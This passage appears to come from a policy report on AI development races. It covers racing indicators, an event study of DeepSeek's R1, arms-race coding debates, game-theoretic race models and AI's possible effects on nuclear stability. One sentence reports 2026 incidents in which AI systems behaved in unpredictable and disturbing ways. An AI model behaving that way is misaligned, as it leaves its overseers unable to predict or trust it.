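The White House called its AI plan "Winning the Race". 80,000 Hours reports that David Sacks, then President Trump's AI adviser, put the American lead at six to nine months and concluded that "every month counts". In 2017, China's State Council set a goal of making the country the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030.

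Statements like these show that a government cares about its position, but they are poor predictors of what it will achieve. Qian thinks Americans regularly mistake Chinese ambitions for achievements. She also asked people in Washington how large a lead the United States would need before it could slow down, and nobody had a clear answer. If the answer is "as large as possible", an assessment that assumes a larger lead will reduce the pressure will be wrong.

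Company safety policies can be more informative because some of them state how the company will respond to a rival's actions. The April 2025 edition of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework says the company may lower its required safeguards if another developer releases a system with a dangerous level of capability and no comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that this had happened and judge that lowering its safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also have to announce the change and keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's.

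Version 3 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect in February 2026, dropped the company's earlier pledge to pause development whenever it lacked adequate safeguards. Anthropic no longer commits to pausing when it lacks a significant lead over its competitors. In a later essay that Qian quotes, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, applies similar reasoning to countries, arguing that American companies can slow down only as much as their lead over China allows.

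OpenAI's exception depends on a rival's carelessness, so it would apply if a careless competitor released a dangerous model while still well behind. Anthropic's depends on a rival's progress, so it would not apply in that case, but it alone would apply if a careful competitor caught up with both companies.

If every developer committed to pause only when it was significantly ahead of all the others, at most one would ever have to pause, and in a close contest none would. Anthropic had no lead over OpenAI on Epoch's June 2026 scores, so it hardly mattered to this condition whether Chinese models were two or eight months behind.

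Neither clause shows that a company has loosened anything. An assessor should record when a company invokes either clause, and keep dated copies of these policies, since companies rewrite them.

| Indicator | Latest value | Likely error | How someone could game it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time at the top | Median about 7 weeks, to June 2026 (Epoch AI) | Overstates rivalry | Release a minor upgrade to regain first place |
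| Lag of Chinese models | About 8 months in spring 2026 (CAISI) | Too short if based on developers' own scores | Train for public tests, or hide the best model |
| Lag of open models | 4 to 6 months, January to May 2026 (Epoch AI) | Probably too short | Train for public tests |
| Release interval | 42 days between the two newest Claude Opus models in May 2026 (Epoch AI) | Overstates speed when steps are small | Give small updates new version numbers |
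| Computing power | US has about 16 times China's (80,000 Hours) | Misses rented or hidden capacity | Announce sites that nobody will build |
| Testing time | Days or weeks for outside testers in 2025 (Brundage) | Could go either way | Start the clock early |
| Safety staff | No regular public figures | Could go either way | Change people's job titles |
| Delayed releases | Pauses by some American developers in 2026 | Overstates care if the real cause is a shortage | Announce an early date, then "delay" |
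| Official strategy | "Winning the Race" (80,000 Hours) | Overstates ability to speed up | Exaggerate the rival to win funding |
| Rival-dependent clauses | OpenAI (April 2025), Anthropic (version 3) | Overstates loosening if nobody uses them | Leave "significant lead" undefined |

### Why speeding up after a release proves little

Even if all of these indicators are in place and a rival speeds up after a programme's release, the release may not be the cause. The rival may have already planned its own release for that month, or both companies may have received the same new chips or read the same research. The rival may also have reacted months earlier, when it heard about the programme, in which case a comparison that starts on release day will miss most of the effect.

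Economists deal with a similar problem through event studies, which they often use to measure how news moves share prices. They estimate how a company's share price would have moved without the news, compare that with how it did move, and check whether the share prices of similar companies that the news wasn't about moved in the same way.

Suppose the three closest competitors of the fictional company with the 6-billion-dollar programme release their next models an average of 8 weeks earlier than they had planned before the company's announcement. Three developers in unrelated markets also release early, by an average of 5 weeks, because a new chip arrived sooner than expected. If the chip helped both groups equally, the announcement accounts for about 8 − 5 = 3 weeks of the competitors' change in schedule.

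This requires the old schedules, which outsiders rarely have. It also requires developers that the announcement did not affect, and there may be none at the frontier.

### DeepSeek's R1 as an event study

R1 is a good test of the method because many people treated it as a turning point. The investor Marc Andreessen called it AI's Sputnik moment, and President Trump called DeepSeek a wake-up call, as Goldstein and Salib report. Nvidia, which makes most of the chips for training AI, lost almost $600 billion in market value in one day, according to 80,000 Hours. *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (Gul, 2026) puts the fall in American technology shares at $1 trillion.

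The method requires an accurate release date. DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025, according to Epoch AI's records, while Goldstein and Salib give 1 January. The difference changes the result because OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, posted on X on 17 January that the company had finalised its small reasoning model o3-mini and planned to ship it in a couple of weeks. The earlier date makes his post look like a response to R1, but it is strong evidence of what OpenAI planned before R1 came out. OpenAI released o3-mini on 31 January, on the schedule Altman had given, so R1 did not noticeably hurry that model.

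For the wider frontier, the observed path is clear enough. The best score on Epoch's index was 142.7 in December 2024, when OpenAI released o1. By 16 April 2025, when it released o3, the best score was 147.1. The expected path is the difficulty, and there are at least three reasonable-looking ways to draw it:

| Expected path | Expected on 16 April 2025 | Observed minus expected |
|---|---|---|
| 14 points a year, starting from o1-mini in September 2024 | 144.9 | +2.2 |
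| 14 points a year, starting from o1 in December 2024 | 147.3 | −0.2 |
| The pace between o1-mini and o1, continued | 150.2 | −3.1 |

Depending on which line is used for comparison, R1 sped up frontier progress, had no effect, or slowed it down. None of the three lines is a good basis for comparison. The rate of 14 points a year comes from Epoch AI's later data, which include the months after R1 and so already contain whatever effect it had. The last line uses only earlier data but is based on just two models. The middle line may seem the most sensible partly because it gives the answer that most people would find believable.

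Models that took the lead after R1 held it for less time. The last three to take it before R1 led for 84, 96 and 98 days, and the next four for 22, 55, 58 and 61. This is the best statistical evidence that R1 made developers hurry, but it is weak. The 22-day lead ended with o3, but OpenAI had already announced o3's results in December 2024, a month before R1. Epoch AI also estimates that progress on the index began to accelerate in April 2024, nine months before R1.

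Comparison cases don't help much either. All the leading developers knew about R1 within days, so none of them can show what would have happened without it. Kimi K3, which DW describes as the latest Chinese model to rock financial markets, was a later shock, but its effect on developers' pace can't be separated from the effects of other events in 2026. That year brought a series of incidents in which AI systems behaved in unpredictable and disturbing ways, and by October Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI had all backed some form of slowdown, according to El Financiero.

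Direct evidence of what people decided is more persuasive than any of these curves. Meta reportedly responded to DeepSeek by setting up teams to study its techniques. About a week after DeepSeek released R1, Sam Altman posted that OpenAI would bring some releases forward. He came close to admitting that R1 changed OpenAI's schedule, but he did not say which releases would move or by how much, and he had a commercial reason to sound energetic.

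R1 also changed people's beliefs about the contest far more than the contest itself. It scored about three points below o1 on Epoch's index and never took the lead, but it prompted Amodei and others to call for tighter limits on chip sales to China. The fall in share prices is a less clear sign of racing, because investors may have expected developers to need fewer chips.

R1 therefore probably raised the pressure that American developers and officials felt, and it redirected some work at Meta. It may also have led OpenAI to release some products earlier. The evidence doesn't show that R1 sped up frontier development overall, or that any company cut its safety testing in response. As with Claude 3, only the companies' own testing schedules could show whether testing was cut.

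### What political scientists learned from coding arms races

Political scientists have argued about similar problems since the 1970s. To find out whether arms races lead to war, they had to decide which historical build-ups counted as races, and their answers depended heavily on that decision.

Michael Wallace's *Arms Races and Escalation* (1979) examined 99 serious disputes between major powers from 1816 to 1965. War broke out in 23 of the 28 disputes that followed an arms race, but in only 3 of the other 71. Critics soon objected that Wallace had split the world wars into separate disputes between pairs of countries, so a single war could count many times. When Paul Diehl recoded the cases in 1983, only a quarter of the disputes that followed a build-up on both sides became wars, and 10 of his 13 wars had no such build-up before them.

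Wallace and Diehl also defined a race differently. Wallace multiplied the two countries' rates of growth in military spending and counted the result as a race if it reached a cut-off. Diehl required both countries to increase their spending by an average of at least 8 per cent a year over three years. With an illustrative cut-off of 90, growth rates of 30 and 3 per cent would be a race only by Wallace's definition (30 × 3 = 90), while growth of 9 per cent in both countries would be a race only by Diehl's (9 × 9 = 81).

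Neither rule checks whether one country was building because of the other. Douglas Gibler, Toby Rider and Marc Hutchison came closer in 2005 by looking only at countries that historians regarded as rivals, and they found that arms races made disputes and wars more likely. Their approach excludes distant countries that happen to arm at the same time, but not rivals that both build up for another reason, such as a third enemy.

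For AI, comparing each company with its own past would make more sense than using an 8 per cent growth threshold, which would be useless because nearly every serious developer would pass it in an ordinary year. Suppose two companies have each increased their computing power by 60 per cent a year to meet customer demand. The first then announces a huge data centre. The second raises its growth to 90 per cent, and its board minutes give the announcement as the reason, while the first continues at 60. A growth threshold would class the two companies as being in an arms race all along. Comparing them with their own past shows that the second has reacted to the first, but there is not yet a race because the first has not reacted in turn.

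An assessor should choose the coding rule before looking at the data, publish it with the result, and try at least one other rule. If the two rules give different answers about whether there is a race, readers need to know that before deciding how to respond.

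## Predicting how rivals' pace and safety effort will respond

An assessor who reports before a programme starts has to use existing knowledge to predict how rivals will react. Formal models can help because the assessor has to specify which quantities matter and can then see how much the prediction changes when one of them is slightly wrong. Nobody appears to have tested the models below on real AI developers.

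### Richardson's equations

Lewis Fry Richardson, a Quaker physicist, began writing equations for the causes of war while he served in an ambulance unit in the First World War, according to Smith (2020), in *The Influence of the Richardson Arms Race Model*. His model of an arms race has one equation for each country:

dx/dt = ky − ax + g

dy/dt = lx − by + h

The variables x and y are the two countries' levels of arms, and dx/dt is the rate at which x changes. The coefficient k measures how strongly the first country reacts to the second's arms, and a measures fatigue, or how much the cost of the first country's existing arms slows its build-up. The constant g is grievance, which makes the first country arm even if its rival has no arms; g is negative if the country is content. For the second country, l, b and h correspond to k, a and g.

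For AI, x and y could be two developers' computing capacity or research spending. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each developer has a = 0.5, k = 0.4 and g = 10, and that time is in years. If the developers start equal, they stay equal, so y = x and growth stops when 0.4x − 0.5x + 10 = 0, which gives x = 10 ÷ (0.5 − 0.4) = 100. If k is 0.45, x settles at 10 ÷ 0.05 = 200. If k is 0.5, the reaction cancels the fatigue and x grows by 10 units a year forever. If k is above 0.5, the growth accelerates.

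So raising k by an eighth, from 0.4 to 0.45, doubles the final effort. An assessor would struggle to notice the difference in time. This is what happens if both developers start at 50:

| k | Effort after 1 year | After 10 years | Eventually |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 54.8 | 81.6 | 100 |
| 0.45 | 57.3 | 109.0 | 200 |
| 0.50 | 60.0 | 150.0 | No limit |
| 0.55 | 62.8 | 212.2 | No limit |

A 5 per cent error in measuring effort after the first year would be enough to confuse the first two rows.

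The error also affects estimates of a single programme's effect. If a programme permanently adds 1 to one developer's g, its rival's effort rises in the long run by l ÷ (ab − kl). That is 0.4 ÷ (0.25 − 0.16) = 4.4 units if both reaction coefficients are 0.4, and 9.5 units if both are 0.45. An assessor who uses these equations should therefore give a range for the response and say whether it includes a race without limit.

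The forecast also depends on what the rival reacts to. Richardson considered a version in which each country responds to the gap between the two levels, so that ky becomes k(y − x). If the rivals are equal, there is no gap, and effort settles at 10 ÷ 0.5 = 20 however large k is. Effort in this version can never grow without limit. Florida State University's *Richardsonian Models of War Psychology* says Richardson rejected it as an adequate description because arms races do happen, although he had no doubt that this kind of rivalry has some effect. For AI, it may be more useful to find out whether a rival worries about the size of a programme or about being behind than to estimate k more accurately.

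Three rivals can be unstable together even if any two of them would be stable alone. Suppose each of three developers has a = 0.5 and reacts to each of the others with k = 0.3. Any two alone would settle down, because 0.3 is less than 0.5. But with all three, each developer reacts to two rivals, and the combined 0.6 is more than 0.5, so the race would run away. Assessing an AI programme's effect on one competitor at a time could therefore miss a runaway race among all of them.

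Richardson applied the model to the years before 1914, with France and Russia on one side and Germany and Austria-Hungary on the other. Their combined defence budgets rose from £199.2 million in 1909 to £289.0 million in 1913. He plotted each year's increase against the average level of spending, and the four points lay close to a straight line with a slope of about 0.73. That slope is his estimate of k − a. Because it is positive, the model predicts that spending will grow at an increasing rate.

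Richardson's line also reached zero growth at about £195 million. Below that level, on his interpretation, goodwill between the alliances would have outweighed their fear, but in 1909 they were already spending slightly more. An invented example has a similar threshold. If a = 0.5, k = 0.55 and g = −10, neither side has a grievance, and effort shrinks if both sides start below 200 but grows without limit if both start above it. One large programme could push both sides over such a threshold. Richardson thought that much of what people blame on aggressive intentions is defensiveness.

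But four points are very little evidence, and other causes could produce the same curve. As Smith explains, spending can grow exponentially because of politics inside each country, or because both are arming against a third. Researchers can also keep changing the measure of arms until the equations fit what they already believed. Most surveys of the research find only limited evidence of stable reaction coefficients. India and Pakistan seemed to fit the model from 1962 to 1997, but the pattern seems to have broken down at about the time both became nuclear powers. Likewise, a coefficient estimated for AI from 2024 data might no longer hold after the next new training method.

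Richardson said his equations showed "what people would do if they did not stop to think". AI developers do think about how their rivals will respond, and their safety effort can change separately from their pace. The later models account for both.

### Racing to the Precipice

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, modelled teams that can get ahead by taking less care. The model has four steps:

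1. Each of n teams has a capability c, which can be anything from 0 to µ with equal likelihood.
2. Each team chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). Its score is c − s, and the highest score wins.
3. The winner builds the first powerful AI. It works with probability s and causes a disaster for everyone with probability 1 − s.
4. A team gets 1 if its own AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if another team's AI works. The number e is enmity. At e = 0 the team doesn't care who succeeds, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

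Since a team can gain at most 1 point by abandoning safety, a large µ means capability mostly decides the winner. The next step is to find a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no team can gain by changing only its own choice, in each of three cases that differ in what the teams know.

If two teams with µ = 2 and e = 1 don't know anyone's capability, even their own, a team that cuts its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε ÷ µ. Winning instead of losing is worth s × e, so the team gains εse ÷ µ. It also loses ε ÷ n, because it wins one time in n and its AI is then less safe. The gain and loss are equal at a safety level of s = µ ÷ (en) = 2 ÷ 2 = 1, so both teams choose total safety and there is no disaster.

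If each team knows only its own capability, it chooses a safety level of s = c ÷ (en − e + 1), which is c ÷ 2 here. A more capable team is more careful because it expects to win anyway. A team with a capability of 1.5 chooses a safety level of 0.75, which leaves a 25 per cent chance of disaster if it wins.

When everyone's capability is public, only the gap between the top two teams matters. The second team can overtake the leader only by setting its safety lower than the leader's by more than the gap. If the leader's safety is s and the gap is Δ, overtaking gives the second team a payoff of at most s − Δ, while losing gives it s(1 − e). The second team has no reason to overtake if s is at most Δ ÷ e, so the leader sets s to Δ ÷ e or 1, whichever is lower.

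Knowing a rival's position raises the danger when the rival is close and lowers it when the rival is far behind. Suppose the teams' capabilities are 1.5 and 1.2. The gap is 0.3, so the leader's safety is 0.3 and the chance of disaster is 70 per cent, compared with 25 per cent when the teams knew only their own capabilities. If the second team's capability is 0.2 instead, the gap is 1.3, so the leader can choose total safety and still stay ahead, and the chance of disaster falls to zero.

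Averaging over all the capabilities the teams might have gives these chances of disaster:

| Teams, enmity and µ | Nobody knows anything | Each knows its own capability | Everything is public |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, e = 1, µ = 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 2 teams, e = 0.5, µ = 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 teams, e = 1, µ = 2 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

The first row shows the paper's best-known result, that more information makes the race more dangerous. In the second row, publishing everything is safer than letting each team know only its own strength. With five teams, the number of competitors matters much more than what they know.

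Lower enmity either reduces the danger in this model or leaves it unchanged. With two teams, µ = 1 and public information, cutting enmity (e) from 1 to 0.5 reduces the chance of disaster from 67 to 42 per cent. Adding teams usually increases the danger. The only exception is that extra teams can reduce it when teams know only their own capabilities and µ is large, because then only weak teams take risks and the best of many teams is unlikely to be weak.

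In 2013, Armstrong and colleagues thought the no-information case was close to reality, because researchers did not know how hard AI was or which approach would work. Developers in 2026 can compare their rivals' published scores, so the public-information case is now closer to reality, though developers still have private information about their unreleased models.

The model also assumes that safety effort always reduces performance. A commenter on the LessWrong page *AI arms race* suggests that developers may need some kinds of safety to make a system effective in the real world. If so, competition would encourage those kinds and discourage only safety work that doesn't improve the product.

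### When luck matters

In *Racing to the Precipice* the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*, add luck to a two-state version. If one state leads by d, counting capability minus safety, its chance of winning is

1 ÷ (1 + exp(−md))

The parameter m measures decisiveness, or how much a small lead determines who wins the race. A lead of 0.1 gives a 52 per cent chance of winning at m = 1, 65 per cent at m = 6 and 99 per cent at m = 50.

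Public information is more dangerous than private information only when decisiveness is high. In the plotted case, the switch comes at m = 6. If two close rivals know they are close and luck matters, neither gains much by cutting safety, so both become more careful. When states know only their own strength, much of the risk comes from weak states that gamble, and these states change their behaviour more slowly as luck becomes more important. The race is never more dangerous when states don't know even their own capability than when they do. This part of the older result holds at every level of decisiveness.

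To use this result, an assessor has to judge how decisive rivals think the race is. Leads on AI benchmarks have mostly lasted weeks, and losing one has not put a major developer out of business, so the race over ordinary releases does not look very decisive. A company that believes the next model will automate AI research may think it is far more decisive. Before the fictional company with the 6-billion-dollar programme publishes its test results, it should consider its rival's position and beliefs, because publication is most dangerous if the rival is very close and believes a small lead would be final.

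Emery-Xu and colleagues also drop the assumption that only the winner can cause a disaster. This fits AI better, since the company in second place also trains and runs powerful systems. Each state then bears the full burden of its own caution but gets only part of the benefit, so it chooses to be less cautious. When no state knows its own strength, this change multiplies safety by γ + (1 − γ)(1 − η), where γ is the winner's share of overall safety and η is the enmity, provided safety was not already at its maximum. If both states contribute equally to overall safety and enmity is 0.9, the multiplier is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.55, so safety falls by 45 per cent.

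The paper illustrates its results with historical cases. In the late 1950s the US Air Force believed the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles, and Khrushchev boasted that his factories were turning them out "like sausages". The United States built missiles quickly. By 1961 it had 40 and had learned that the Soviet Union had only 4. Better information might have slowed that race. But the public launch of Sputnik in 1957 led President Eisenhower to speed up a satellite programme that he had not treated as urgent. These cases show that both reactions are possible, but they were chosen to illustrate the model and don't test it. They are also stronger evidence about pace than about safety.

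Emery-Xu and colleagues note an exception to the claim that a large gap makes a race safer. They cite work by Stafford and others that finds a larger gap increases the risk when enmity is high. In the related paper *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a lagging state avoids using a risky technology until it catches up if the rivals are only moderately hostile or the laggard is not very capable. An assessor should not assume that a bitter rival will give up because it is far behind.

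### Commitments to go slower

The models so far describe how rivals respond to a threat, but a developer may also want to know how rivals would respond to restraint. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) quotes a prediction that US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent made in September 2026: "You can't, because the Chinese won't pause."

Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) reach a more hopeful conclusion about companies in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*. In their model, firms racing to build AGI divide scarce resources between speed, which makes a firm more likely to be first, and safety, which makes a catastrophe less likely but slows the firm down. Being first is enormously valuable, and a catastrophe hurts every firm, including those that stayed out of the race.

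The model gives four results that matter for an assessment:

- If the same total resources are spread over more firms, the firms spend more of them on speed, and the risk of catastrophe once someone builds AGI goes up.
- Above a critical number of firms, they keep racing even though achieving AGI has a negative expected value for them. A firm that drops out would still suffer from a rival's catastrophe, so it may as well try to win.
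- More resources for each firm always bring AGI sooner. They can make it safer when there are few firms, but make it more dangerous when there are many.
- A firm that credibly commits to more safety and a slower pace can lead its competitors to slow down too, and everyone can end up better off.

UChicago Harris (2026), the policy school where two of the authors work, concludes from the third result that limits on computing power do not always help, and that a government might do better to reduce the number of competitors and give the rest room to work on safety. This matters for any assessment that proposes a smaller programme as the safer alternative.

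The result about commitment doesn't depend on the details of the Chicago model, because it also appears when a commitment is added to *Racing to the Precipice*. If two teams know neither their own capability nor each other's, and e = 1 and µ = 1, each chooses a safety level of 0.5. Each team then has a 50 per cent chance of winning and a 50 per cent chance that its AI is safe if it wins, so its chance of success is 25 per cent. The chance of disaster is 50 per cent. If one team instead commits to total safety and the other knows it, the second team's best reply is to raise its own safety to 0.82, because it can now win two times in three without taking such large risks. The chance of disaster falls to 12 per cent. The committed team wins only one time in three, but its AI is always safe, so its chance of success rises from 25 to 33 per cent.

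The committed team can do much worse when capabilities are public. In the earlier example, where the teams have capabilities of 1.5 and 1.2 and e = 1, the leader wins with a safety level of 0.3 if it makes no commitment. If it commits to total safety, the second team can overtake it with a safety level just under 0.7. The chance of disaster falls from 70 to about 30 per cent, but the leader's chance of success falls from 30 per cent to zero. A self-interested leader would therefore refuse to commit, even though its restraint would make this race safer.

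When a company is close to its rivals and a small lead decides the race, it has good reason to make its restraint conditional on theirs. In other cases, it may give up less by holding back alone than it thinks.

The rival must also believe the commitment. A safety policy gives a rival little reason to slow down if the developer can rewrite it, or if it allows weaker safeguards when a competitor loosens its own. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) examines ways for states to make restraint believable, including limiting their own later choices and taking on costs they can't recover. A company could limit its choices by giving an outside body the power to stop a training run. It could take on unrecoverable costs by spending money early on safety work that would be useless in a faster programme.

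### Races in which rivals can change their minds

In both the Chicago model and *Racing to the Precipice*, each competitor makes a single, permanent decision. Real developers can speed up, pause and respond to each other for years. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two profit-maximising firms that can change speed at any time. A safety threshold, representing progress in safety research and institutions, rises at a fixed rate. While the leading firm's capability is above the threshold, a disaster could end both firms' profits.

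The paper compares two patterns. In one, both firms always race. In the other, called pacing, the leader may slow down or stop while its rival catches up, and then both firms advance no faster than safety improves. Pacing can fail if the firms start too far above the threshold, because waiting then means losing too much.

Whether constant racing or pacing lasts depends on the effective hazard, a single number for how dangerous it is to race. Suppose a firm's profit grows at a rate of 2 with its own capability and falls at a rate of 1 with its rival's, and safety advances at half the firms' top speed. Pacing is then an equilibrium when the hazard is above (1 − 0.5) × (2 − 1) = 0.5, and constant racing is an equilibrium when it is below (1 − 0.5) × 2 = 1. Between 0.5 and 1, both are equilibria.

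In this middle range, the same firm facing the same danger might race or slow down, depending on what it expects its rival to do. In one example, the hazard is 0.9 and the firm has a small lead. If its rival will race regardless, the leader earns 0.3396 per unit of its starting profit by slowing down until the rival catches up, and 0.3448 by racing at once. Slowing down earns only 1.5 per cent less, but that is enough to make the leader race.

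To tell which equilibrium the rivals are in, an assessor would need to know what each believes about the other. Measuring the danger would not be enough. Statements like Bessent's are evidence of those beliefs, but they may also be self-fulfilling, because a Chinese official who hears that the United States can't pause has less reason to suggest a pause.

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) similarly compares two situations that rival states can face. In the first, both would prefer a mutual pause but fear that the other would race on alone. In the second, which is most common when the states are nearly level, racing is the only stable outcome. An assessor who treats every race as the second kind will overlook agreements that could have worked.

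### Knowing where a rival is, and knowing what it is doing

Information seems to have opposite effects in these models. Fudenberg and Koh find that pacing is harder to sustain if firms can hide their internal models for a time before deployment, because a firm that cheats can build a larger lead before its rival notices. With the profit rates above, a discount rate of 3 and a constant risk above the threshold, firms can sustain pacing with a delay of up to 0.09 units of time at a hazard of 0.6, and up to 0.61 at a hazard of 0.9, where a unit is the time a firm needs at top speed to add one unit of capability. The longest tolerable delay is about seven times as long when the hazard is 50% higher, because cheating is then less attractive.

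The difference comes from how the information is used. In *Racing to the Precipice*, teams learn how close their rivals are before making a single choice. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a firm can see that a rival has stopped pacing and respond. A company could therefore reveal whether it is keeping to an agreed pace without publishing everything its model can do. For example, an outside inspector could confirm that no training run exceeds an agreed size while revealing little about how close the company is to its rivals.

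Even this second kind can backfire. The newsletter Import AI (2026) describes a model in which faster detection means a firm loses less by waiting for its rival to stop first. When the firms trust each other moderately, more transparency can at first remove the equilibrium in which both stop early, and restore it only once detection is fast enough. When trust is low, they race until disaster in every equilibrium. A modest improvement in monitoring might therefore have no effect at first, or make matters worse.

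### Warnings that rivals don't believe

*A model of early warning systems in an AI race*, a paper from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, suggests that sharing evidence of danger may not get developers to slow down, because labs that fear losing their place act only when the risk is very high. The author calls this a hysteresis trap.

In Richardson's equations, each side reacts at once to any change in the other's effort. A lab in this trap may not react until its estimate of the risk crosses a threshold. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a lab should act at a 20 per cent risk of disaster but waits for 60 per cent because it fears losing its place. It would not respond to a warning that raised its estimate from 25 to 50 per cent, but it would act on a much weaker one that raised it from 58 to 62 per cent. An assessor who assumed a proportional response would overestimate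 the lab's reaction to the first warning and underestimate its reaction to the second.

Distrust makes the problem worse. Suppose a lab thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that a danger is real, and its rival would certainly send a warning if it were. If the rival would also send a false warning 5 per cent of the time, a warning raises the lab's estimate to 0.1 ÷ (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.05) = 69 per cent. But if the lab suspects that the rival would send a false warning half the time to slow the lab down, its estimate rises only to 0.1 ÷ (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.5) = 18 per cent. A positive result from the lab's own rough test, which detects a real danger 80 per cent of the time and raises a false alarm 20 per cent of the time, would then raise the estimate to 47 per cent. This is why a lab's own ability to check a warning matters so much in the paper's model.

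The paper also offers a simplified way to score early warnings and judge how easily a lab could manipulate current warning systems. The lesson for a developer is to share the test along with its result, if the test is safe to share.

A limited disaster would be harder to dismiss than a rival's report, but it might not help much either. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that such a "warning shot" would do little to slow a winner-takes-all race unless it changed what competitors stood to gain or lose, for example by leading governments to make developers liable for the harm. In some conditions it would speed the race up. Assessors who assume that everyone will slow down after the first serious accident should explain what would make them do so.

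### Which results an assessor can use

The finding that more competitors make a race more dangerous has fairly broad support. It appears in the Chicago model and in most versions of the *Racing to the Precipice* model, and extra rivals can also make Richardson's equations unstable. But several of these models assume that greater safety means slower development. Their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because they could all be wrong if that assumption fails.

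Assessors should be more careful with results about information and commitment. Before relying on one, they should run the same case through a second model with different assumptions. If the answer changes, the assessment should name the assumption responsible, because the developer or government needs to investigate it.

| Model | What it needs | Can an assessor observe it? | Main conclusion | Does it survive a change of model? |
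|---|---|---|---|---|
| Richardson | Each side's effort, reaction, fatigue and grievance | Effort partly; the rest only by estimating from past behaviour | A slightly stronger reaction can turn a stable contest into a runaway race | Partly: it fails if rivals react only to the gap between them |
| Armstrong and colleagues | Capabilities, enmity, number of teams, how much capability matters | Number of teams, and rough capabilities from tests; enmity hardly at all | Knowing rivals' positions raises the danger | No: it depends on enmity, closeness and luck |
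| Emery-Xu and colleagues | The same, plus decisiveness and the loser's share of safety | Decisiveness only through what rivals say and do | Public information is worse than private only in decisive races | Not for monitoring, which can help even when a lead is valuable |
| Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues | Number of firms, their resources, the prize, the risk of catastrophe | Firms, and some of their spending; the risk is a guess | More firms mean more risk; a credible commitment slows rivals | The first mostly; the second can fail when a close rival can overtake, or races regardless |
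| Fudenberg and Koh | Hazard, speed of safety progress, profits, delay before deployment | Profits and some delays; hazard and safety progress only roughly | Racing and pacing can both be stable; hidden progress makes pacing harder | The first also appears in the model in Import AI; there, more transparency can backfire |
| *A model of early warning systems in an AI race* | Each lab's private evidence, its threshold for acting, its trust in the other | Hardly at all from outside; labs could reveal thresholds | Strong warnings may not produce joint action | Broadly: a warning shot alone also fails in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* |

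## Testing for effects on strategic stability

Models of races describe how fast and how carefully competitors will work, but not whether their governments might go to war. An assessor can look for five ways a programme might make war more likely. The programme could help a state find hidden nuclear forces, attack the systems that command them, or shoot down missiles. It could also leave leaders less time to decide, or provoke a preventive attack by convincing a rival that it will soon be permanently weaker.

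Jim Mitre and Joel Predd's *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems*, a 2025 paper for the research organisation RAND, gives a broader list of dangers: sudden "wonder weapons", broad shifts in national power, non-experts who can make weapons of mass destruction, AI systems that act on their own, and instability. Wonder weapons and instability belong in a test for strategic stability. A broad shift in power belongs there if a rival expects it and might attack to prevent it. Helping a terrorist make a pathogen is a grave danger, but ordinary misuse tests already cover it.

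*AI and International Security* (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026), written for OpenAI, draws on interviews with 18 experts and lists technical questions that AI developers could help to answer. Two of these are whether AI will speed up science that matters to armed forces, and whether it could make significant discoveries inside a data centre while outsiders see almost nothing. An assessor could put both questions to a developer's researchers. But all 18 experts worked at American institutions, including OpenAI, so the paper is a poor guide to what would alarm China or Russia.

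### Finding hidden nuclear forces

Submarines with nuclear missiles deter an attack because the attacker can't find and destroy them. A state that could find most of its rival's submarines would have less to fear from retaliation. The rival would know this, and in a crisis it might fire early or let its commanders fire without orders.

A general-purpose model would probably affect submarine detection indirectly, through research. Pruet and colleagues describe one possible route. Sensors made from superconductors, which carry electricity without resistance, can respond to the faint magnetic disturbance from a metal hull. A material that superconducts at higher temperatures would be easier to use at sea, and researchers are using AI to look for one. As of February 2026, nobody had confirmed a breakthrough.

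The paper gives an example in which, by 2030, AI makes progress in undersea sensing ten times faster. Ten years later, the field would have made a century of progress at the old rate, before the last of the US Navy's twelve planned Columbia-class submarines had gone on its first patrol. This is an illustration, not a forecast. Pruet and colleagues found very few measurements of how much AI speeds up science, and expert opinion ranged widely. Microsoft's chief executive wanted to fit the next 250 years of chemistry and materials science into 25. The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan warned that AI might slow science down, because researchers could keep a wrong theory for longer if AI helped them make good predictions with it.

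AI might also find forces without new sensors, by combining information that nobody thought to protect. The paper reports that Anne Neuberger, a former US deputy national security adviser, said enemies could find American forces from patterns in their operations. An assessor should probably worry about this sooner than about superconductors, because it needs data and a good model but no new hardware.

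The main doubt is whether an attacker could find enough submarines. Suppose a state has ten at sea and its rival has a 95 per cent chance of destroying each one, independently of the others. The chance of destroying all ten is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60 per cent, which leaves a 40 per cent chance that at least one survives to fire. In the volume by Kreps and colleagues, Fearon adds that the defender can use decoys, move its forces at random and keep other ways of delivering its weapons.

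His argument is persuasive about a peacetime attack. But in a crisis, leaders who think war is coming anyway may prefer destroying nine submarines to destroying none. The defending state can reduce this temptation by keeping more submarines at sea and spreading its weapons among different kinds of launcher. A developer can do less, since research on superconductors also helps people who build power grids and medical scanners. It could still refuse to help with work aimed specifically at tracking submarines.

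### Attacks on command systems

Missiles that survive an attack are no use to a government that can't order their launch. A state that fears a cyberattack on its command system might therefore fire early. It could also mistake spying for the start of an attack, because an intruder reading messages looks much like one preparing to block them. Pruet and colleagues add that if AI found a way to break encryption, an attacker could forge messages as well as read them.

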